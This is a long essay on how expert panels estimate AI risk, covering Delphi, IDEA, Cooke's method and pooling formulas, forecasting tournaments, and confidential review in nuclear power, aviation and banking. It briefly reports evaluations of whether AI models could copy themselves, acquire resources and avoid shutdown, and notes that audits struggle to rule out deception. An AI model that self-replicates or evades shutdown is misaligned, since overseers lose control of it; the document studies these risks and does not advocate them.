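People's estimates are also pulled toward the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of volunteers and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. In a meeting, the first figure an expert names can anchor the other experts' estimates in the same way.

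Groups also spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when each member had only part of the relevant information than when every member had all of it. This is a particular danger with confidential evidence. If five assessors have read a company's risk report and one has also read the raw transcripts, the conversation will tend to stay on the report.

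### Delphi

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' judgements. The oldest well-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed in the early 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same question, and each answers separately and gives reasons. The coordinator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. After a few rounds, when the answers no longer change much, the coordinator reports the median and, ideally, the spread.

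In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest answer was at first 100 times the lowest, but after five rounds it was about twice the lowest. The panel was closed and its subject secret, and the account came out about ten years later. The trial showed that Delphi can produce agreement, but not whether the estimates were accurate, because nobody could check them against a real war.

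Later experiments tested Delphi groups on questions with known answers, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. That is a good record, though many participants were students answering general knowledge questions. Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. An expert with a sound reason for an unusual answer sees the majority's figure in every round and may get tired of defending their own.

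### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, developed by Mark Burgman and other researchers in Australia, restores discussion among the experts. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ, without having to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

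The private first estimate limits anchoring, because all the experts commit to a number before they hear anyone else's. The private second estimate lets them change their minds, or refuse to, without losing face. During the discussion in between, the one person who read the transcripts can explain an odd estimate.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in 2018 on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. Pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved them further, partly because participants discovered that they had read a question differently. Another project used a version of IDEA to predict which social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and was right 84% of the time in a validation study. Both projects asked questions that could be settled fairly soon,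 which helps organisers find out whether the procedure works and experts learn from their mistakes.

### Cooke's method

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge their own uncertainty well. Besides the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

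These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser compares these expected fractions, pᵢ, with the observed fractions, sᵢ, by calculating I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two diverge. With n seed questions, 2nI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The organiser uses this distribution to calculate the expert's accuracy score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

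Suppose there are 20 seed questions. One expert's four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, which gives the maximum score of 1. An overconfident colleague's ranges contain five each, so half the answers lie outside limits that should have contained 90% of them. For this colleague, I is 0.51, 2nI is 20.4, and the score is about 0.00014. The organiser multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since otherwise an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Even after this adjustment, the overconfident expert has almost no influence.

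Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. On a measure that combines accuracy with precision, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did somewhat better on accuracy alone. Cooke was testing his own method, and other researchers have disputed how much the weights add.

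Applying this to AI is difficult because the seed questions have to resemble the real one. An expert can have an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead and no special insight into whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe risks to humanity's survival as an area with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

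### Turning five estimates into one

After the last round, the organiser has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the risk from a model at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5. For n experts with estimates pᵢ, the pooled odds are o = (∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o). The five estimates give pooled odds of 0.084, or a probability of 7.7%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use this method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, partly because the pooled chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would not guarantee that.

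None of the three methods is correct in every case. The mean makes sense if one of the five experts is right and the reader has no idea which. The median limits the influence of a single extreme answer, even when that answer is well informed. The average on odds responds strongly to experts who are nearly certain, including those nearly certain that the event will not happen.

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Average on odds |
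|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60% | 5% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| The lowest falls to 0.01% | 5% | 17.4% | 3.2% |

If a government had decided to delay any model with a risk above 10%, it would delay this one using the mean of the original estimates but allow its release using either of the other two formulas. An organiser who chose the formula after seeing the estimates would in effect be deciding whether the model is delayed.

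Publishing only the pooled figure also hides how far the experts disagree. This panel's median would be the same if every member had said 5%, but its highest estimate is 60 times its lowest, and one expert thinks disaster is more likely than not. That expert may be wrong, but if they are the one who read the transcripts, the median leaves out the most important thing the panel learned. An assessor can usually publish all five estimates without naming the experts or revealing anything about how the model works.

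### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration

Most of the detailed evidence about structured judgement on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were experts in particular risks and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, mainly in geopolitics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

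By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants had not argued for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the strongest arguments for worrying.

The institute tested this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, wrote out their reasons and debated online. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for a "crux", a question whose answer would change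 their minds.

A worried group and a sceptical group debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small change was unrelated to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the reaction of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

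By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged up to 2%, and the worried group's began at 2.4%. The median of all 22 would therefore have been 2.2%, which was nobody's estimate. The mean would have been about 12%. Reporting either number alone would have given the false impression that the group shared a view.

The collaboration was much better at explaining the disagreement. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. Both expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they differed on what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of AI doing severe damage to humanity over the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.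 The sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in practice.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The worried group's median forecast was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

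The arithmetic of probability explains part of this. A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect most tests to change their minds very little, although an unexpected result could still change them a lot.

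METR's May 2026 report is relevant to that crux but does not settle it. It found that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down, which seems to fall short of the crux's third condition.

The study is a limited guide to other panels. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts on the worried side. A panel with a more typical range of views might converge more or have less to argue about.

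### Forecasts about biological risk

For its 2025 study, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

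The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models harder to trick and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasts like these can help a government choose between policies even if the absolute numbers are unreliable, as long as the experts are roughly right about which measures matter.

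The institute's next survey is a reason to be careful with the 1.5%, because it suggests that experts who say a result would alarm them may be less alarmed when it arrives. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a slightly broader kind of outbreak was in 2028. AI had passed the virology test by then, but the median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and wording.

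The 77 also predicted the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would finish the three main tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%. The virologists were the least accurate even though they knew the laboratory work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but the ranking held up when Parry and colleagues tested it.

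Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates of risk under different possible results of a future trial moved noticeably closer together. This is the best example of growing agreement in the institute's AI studies. But because participants saw the results and the forecasts together, the survey can't show whether evidence or conformity made their estimates converge.

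### The continuing panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP is mainly a survey, so it provides more evidence of what experts believe than of how deliberation changes their beliefs.

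The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how slowly beliefs about AI's importance change. It compares answers given nine months apart on how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale of technological importance. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Although AI progressed very fast during that period, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

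LEAP also separates uncertainty about the pace of AI from uncertainty about its dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Two figures are more useful than a single number between them because readers can use the one that matches the pace they expect.

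The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. One LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe progress as "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance that a majority will. Critics spotted the problem in November 2025 because the institute had published the exact question. The institute then revised its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Outsiders could not have found such a mistake if a closed panel had published only its final figure.

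### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecasts were substantially more accurate than individual ones but still did not beat the trend rule.

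On AI, both groups expected too little. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress, and experts 24.6%. The four are closely related, so this is less damning than four independent mistakes would be. Later forecasts had mixed results:

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did in July 2025 |
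| When will AI match a top team on the virology test? | After 2030 for most participants | By April 2025 |
| How many novices with language models will finish the laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| By the end of 2026, how long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time? | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 (experts) | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

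The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day. Some LEAP experts had given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so their 10% was not purely a judgement about AI. The panel had also disagreed widely. Its median forecast was a 20% chance by 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

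In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave such a breakthrough a 20% chance of happening by 2030, while the worried group gave it 10%. Neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much. The proof is therefore a striking failure to forecast progress in mathematics, but by the participants' own account it settles little about the risk.

The forecasters in the table underestimated what models could do on tests but overestimated what novices could do with them, so an organiser can't correct the errors by raising every estimate. An expert who expects AI to improve quickly may still be right to doubt that it will help an amateur in a laboratory.

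### More accurate, clearer or closer together

An expert panel might produce more accurate estimates, a clearer account of why its members disagree, or agreement. It can achieve one of these without another. RAND's seven experts came much closer to agreeing on a number that nobody could check. The two sides in 2023 came to understand each other well but barely changed their views.

Structured procedures have made estimates more accurate in other fields, at least on questions whose answers could be checked. The evidence on AI is thinner. Pooling improved the tournament's short-term forecasts, but an organiser can take a median without any discussion among participants. Nobody can yet say whether deliberation improved the estimates of catastrophic risk. Short-term accuracy does not help identify the best judges of that risk either, because it had almost no correlation with views on long-term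 risk in the tournament. Weighting participants by their short-term accuracy, an approach similar to Cooke's method, would probably have left the disagreement about as wide.

The AI studies support the second result best. They traced the disagreement to what happens after powerful AI arrives and to how far people trust theoretical arguments. They also identified findings that should change people's minds, which an assessor can use to choose which tests to run next. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, so one set of tests is unlikely to satisfy both.

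Participants rarely agreed, and they still deferred to others despite the structured format. For the sceptics, the most informative question overall was whether superforecasters would change their views by 2030. For the worried group, the most informative question due to resolve by then was whether five well-known safety researchers would change theirs. Such deference can be sensible, since respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason. But the experts' estimates are then not independent, and a panel of 20 people who all follow the same few colleagues provides less information than it appears to.

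### Closed panels on AI risk

All these studies asked people to judge largely public evidence. Very few published accounts describe closed panels, in which outside experts read a developer's confidential files and then make estimates under a fixed procedure. Some such panels, particularly inside governments, may have met without leaving a public record, just as RAND's panel left none for a decade.

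The closest published examples each lack something. The seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index kept their individual grades private, but they worked from public documents. A small group at METR read four companies' private evidence in early 2026 but published only joint conclusions, not each member's estimate. METR came closer in November, when it attributed its estimate of Anthropic's speed to most of its team. That showed readers that the team was not unanimous, but not how the others differed.

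A closed panel could follow the IDEA protocol with few changes. The experts would read the files, estimate privately, discuss the evidence and estimate again. The organiser would then publish the exact question, every estimate from both rounds and as much of the reasoning as possible without revealing the company's secrets. Rosenberg and colleagues did much of this in 2023, using aliases so that readers could follow each participant's reasoning through the debate without learning who it was. Hiding names may also affect how frankly experts speak. On a panel of five, however, the company's staff could probably guess who gave which estimate, and a larger panel would require showing the files to more people.

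## Evidence from other fields on private and published expert review

Defenders of closed panels often say that experts speak more frankly when nobody outside will read their words. They also say that companies may tell a discreet reviewer things they would never publish. A rule change at the US Federal Reserve allows a test of the claim about experts. The claim about companies is harder to test, but nuclear power, aviation and banking have relied on it for decades.

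### Preparation and conformity

Publicity should make experts who care about their reputation prepare better, because outsiders will see how well they know the subject. But it should also make them more reluctant to disagree, because being wrong alone looks worse than making the same mistake as everyone else.

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled how hard people work when outsiders judge their ability from the quality of their work. In his model, people work harder until the burden of an extra unit of effort equals Σ βˢh/(H + sh), where the sum runs over future periods s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here β is how much they value each period relative to the one before, h is how clearly outsiders can see the quality of their work, and H is how much outsiders already know about their ability.

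Publicity raises h. If h rises from 0.1 to 1, then, counting only the next period and ignoring β, the reward for effort rises from 0.09 to 0.5 for a newcomer with an H of 1, but only from 0.01 to 0.09 for a veteran with an H of 10. Publicity should therefore increase newcomers' effort most. Newcomers should also conform most, since they have more to prove and are less sure of their ability. Experts who are confident in their ability may instead exaggerate their disagreements to look clever.

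A small amount of conformity may do little harm, but the damage can grow quickly. Suppose five experts vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right 84% of the time. Now suppose that publicity makes them prepare, so that each is right 75% of the time, but one member starts copying the chair. The majority is still right 84% of the time. If two members copy the chair, the three of them always form a majority, so the panel is right only as often as the chair, 75% of the time.

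### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when full: seven Federal Reserve governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting and soon extended this policy to new ones.

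Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The news surprised most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, so researchers can compare how they spoke when they thought their words were private with how they spoke afterwards.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to compare debate on the Federal Open Market Committee before and after members expected it to be published. They found that members became less willing to dissent aloud afterward. They used a record of the interest rates that members argued for at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to measure how often members disagreed aloud with Chairman Greenspan's proposal. Formal votes would have hidden most of this disagreement. From 1970 to 2008, members' stated preferences differed from the final decision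 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used the same data but left out 1993, when some members may already have known. In its raw counts, voting members voiced 48 dissents in 325 opinions (15%) from 1989 to 1992, and 27 in 320 (8%) from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. It seems unlikely that dissent fell because an easier economy gave members less to argue about, since the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period.

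Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for the benefits of transparency as well as its costs. They used software that groups words into topics to analyse what each member talked about. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the debate on interest rates, in which they respond to the chairman and each other.

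In the debate on interest rates, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions after the change, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers. Members seem to have replaced some conversation with prepared speeches. Part of the fall in statements may be an artefact, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

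Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, since editing and the state of the economy should affect both alike. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, newcomers cited more numbers and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy. In the debate on interest rates, they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to Greenspan's position. The theory predicts this pattern. When the researchers ran a test as if the rules had changed in October 1990, they found no similar pattern.

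To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by whether the topics that member raised later appeared in colleagues' remarks. Newcomers gained influence after the change, even over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as conformity. However, they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and influential members can still be wrong.

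Meade and Stasavage found that dissent fell across the committee. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members discussed and found no significant change on average, only a shift among newcomers relative to veterans. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the difference was not significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that members dissented less, but weaker evidence that newcomers' fear for their reputation was the cause.

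Members may also have moved their arguments outside the meetings. Swank and colleagues point out that governors' voiced dissents fell from 17 to 5, while those of the regional presidents fell only from 31 to 22. The governors worked in the same building and could settle differences with Greenspan before the meeting, and a former governor's memoir describes such talks. Because these talks were unrecorded, it is unclear whether they became more common after 1993. They do not explain the newcomers' behaviour, because Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger with the governors other than Greenspan left out.

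The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), suggests that less dissent may even be a good sign. Using 5,570 recommendations made between 1970 and 2008, it estimates that members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, although they did better under secrecy during booms. The study's explanation is that members who habitually favoured high or low rates suppressed that bias to appear competent and impartial.

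That estimate depends heavily on the model behind it. Iaryczower and colleagues assume that in each meeting the economy is in one of two states, each with one correct policy. They infer the state from the forecasts available at the time and from members' recommendations, so a committee that agreed on the wrong policy could look better than it was.

Privacy does not seem to have freed members from the chair's influence either. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990. Until 1976, the committee routinely published detailed records of its discussions after about five years, so members could expect lasting privacy only after that. According to UT Austin's summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members often disagreed, but the committee still presented a united front because of the chair's power.

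All these studies concern the publication of named people's exact words, so they give little reason to withhold a panel's evidence or its members' final estimates. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and the Bank does not publish that discussion. On the second day, members read out prepared explanations of their positions, which the Bank promised in 2015 to publish after eight years. A closed panel on AI risk that followed the IDEA protocol could divide its work the same way.

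### Private peer review of nuclear plants

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends experienced engineers and operators to inspect each plant and report privately to its managers. Every American company with a nuclear plant is a member, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the outlet that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

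INPO keeps its plant evaluations secret. The public can read the NRC's own inspection reports and some joint documents, such as the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the NRC presents to other countries. In response to a records request, the NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gives it no access to certain reports on problems at plants. For evaluations of plants under construction, INPO expected its members to let NRC inspectors read the reports on site, according to Law Insider's *INPO ACTIVITIES Sample Clauses*. An inspector who reads a report without taking a copy can learn from it without creating a record that the public could request.

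The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over the power companies, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO. INPO's influence comes partly from the companies' chief executives, who see how their plants compare. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes that influence to the executives' involvement and to private but highly critical reviews, rather than to fines or public embarrassment.

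The companies also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, a serious accident at one reactor can cost the owners of all other reactors more than $150 million for each reactor they own. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that this made the companies each other's insurers, and that a company would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance for a plant outside INPO.

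The NRC's power to close plants also makes INPO's private criticism more effective. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. According to a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years with little success. After the closure, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

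American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal. The country has had no comparable accident since. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed to this record, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years and companies gained experience, so nobody can say how much the Institute helped. Running time is a better measure of reliability than of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had grown for years despite private reviews and public inspections.

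### Confidential incident reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme for reporting aviation safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report incidents to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for details before deleting the names.

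NASA keeps secret the identities of people who report aviation safety problems to it, and publishes many of their reports without names in a searchable database. The FAA can still punish people for violations it discovers through other sources, but a person who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually avoids the penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings.

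NASA has received about two million confidential aviation safety reports, and it warns controllers, airlines and manufacturers when a report describes an urgent hazard. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Better aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also contributed, so this record does not measure the effect of confidential reporting. The reports also cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

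Good information prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found, in data from roughly the previous three years, more than 15,000 close passes between aeroplanes and helicopters at that airport. The Federal Aviation Administration could have spotted the danger, but outsiders who might have pressed it to act did not know how many close passes there had been.

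### Secret bank ratings and public stress tests

American bank supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market risk. The bank learns its rating but may not publish it. Supervisors can read its internal files, order changes, fine it, remove managers and, in the worst cases, have it closed. A bad rating can also raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums. The public sees the bank's regular financial reports and formal enforcement orders, but not the rating or most of the examiners' criticisms.

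Bank supervisors keep ratings secret partly to encourage frankness and partly because publishing a poor rating could cause the bank to fail. If depositors read that a bank is weak and all withdraw their money, it may collapse even if it could have recovered.

During the financial crisis, investors did not know which banks were safe and were avoiding all of them. Supervisors decided that keeping their assessments secret had become more dangerous than publishing them. On 7 May 2009 the Federal Reserve published its estimates of how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a deep recession. Ten of the groups needed to add a total of about $75 billion in capital.

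Publication did not start a run, and the banks raised most of the money from private investors. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later called the tests a turning point in the crisis. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital, but not how much they would need. The published figures therefore gave outsiders new information even about banks they already watched closely.

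The government had also promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so any shortfall that was disclosed could be filled. Published results are only as credible as the tests behind them. In July 2010, European supervisors published tests of 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

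Secrecy can also hide supervisors' own mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve disclosed this seven weeks later in a review that criticised its staff for acting too slowly. Because the findings were confidential, outsiders could not have asked before the collapse why so many remained open.

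### Conditions that frontier AI meets or lacks

The three schemes suggest that confidential review works best when someone has the power to act on a reviewer's findings, when one company's accident hurts the others, and when companies gain financially from a good review. It also helps if companies can share safety information without losing customers, and if the public eventually learns about the worst failures. Frontier AI developers partly meet some of these conditions.

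| Condition | Nuclear plants | Aviation | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority with its own access and power to punish | NRC | FAA | Bank supervisors | Partly in the EU, mostly lacking in the US |
| One member's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Strongly | In a crisis | Probably, if it is severe |
| Money depends on safety reviews | Insurance and shared liability | Insurance and the right to fly | Deposit insurance and capital rules | Very little so far |
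| Companies can safely share what they learn | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Rarely |
| The public learns about major failures | Yes | Yes | Usually afterwards | Sometimes, with redactions |

The biggest gap is that frontier AI lacks a regulator with full access. INPO can be discreet because the NRC has inspectors at every nuclear plant and can close a plant. The FAA can do without NASA's reports because it has other ways to investigate. By contrast, US federal testers see frontier models by agreement, and California does not routinely receive unredacted safety frameworks. The EU's AI Office comes closer, because developers that follow its Code of Practice must send it their full reports. Without such a regulator, a private reviewer may be the only outsider who knows about a problem, and may have no way to make the developer fix it.

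A reviewer also needs to be able to detect deception. INPO's inspectors can watch operators at work, and bank examiners can compare a loan file with the accounts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits and thought that auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest. They considered the top two levels infeasible at the time and described the lowest as the best existing practice. METR later worked inside Anthropic and went deeper than most earlier assessments, but still could not search everything.

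Developers share an interest in preventing a catastrophe at any one of them, as power companies did after Three Mile Island, because a severe accident would probably bring strict rules for the whole industry. A text on the NRC's website gives this shared risk as the reason power companies accepted INPO's reviews. But most of those companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so they did not lose customers when a plant closed for repairs. An AI developer that delays a model to fix a fault may lose customers to rivals within weeks.

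Competition also makes it harder to spread what reviewers learn. INPO's inspectors carry good ideas from one plant to the next, which is one of the main benefits of the scheme. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list this sharing of ideas between AI developers as a risk to developers' secrets. They think contracts and separate teams can reduce that risk, but those measures would also keep useful safety lessons from reaching other developers.

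Insurance could give developers a financial reason to act on assessments, but an assessor's verdict now rarely changes what a developer pays for cover. Developers also don't automatically owe anything when another developer's model causes harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would want to see unfavourable assessments, even if the public could not. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer could pay, so insurance would do most to prevent smaller accidents.

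The public record of AI failures is uneven. Developers have disclosed several serious incidents, and outsiders have investigated some of them. But the company involved could redact the investigators' findings about the attack on Hugging Face, which an airline cannot do to the Safety Board's report on a crash. A public account of a failure is often the only way to find out whether confidential reviewers missed the problem or saw it and were ignored.

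Some reasons for secrecy are weaker for AI than in the other fields. Bank ratings are kept secret because a bank can fail if people believe it will. That reason does not justify keeping an AI assessor's verdict secret, since public distrust does not make a model more dangerous. A poor overall grade would also do little to help attackers.

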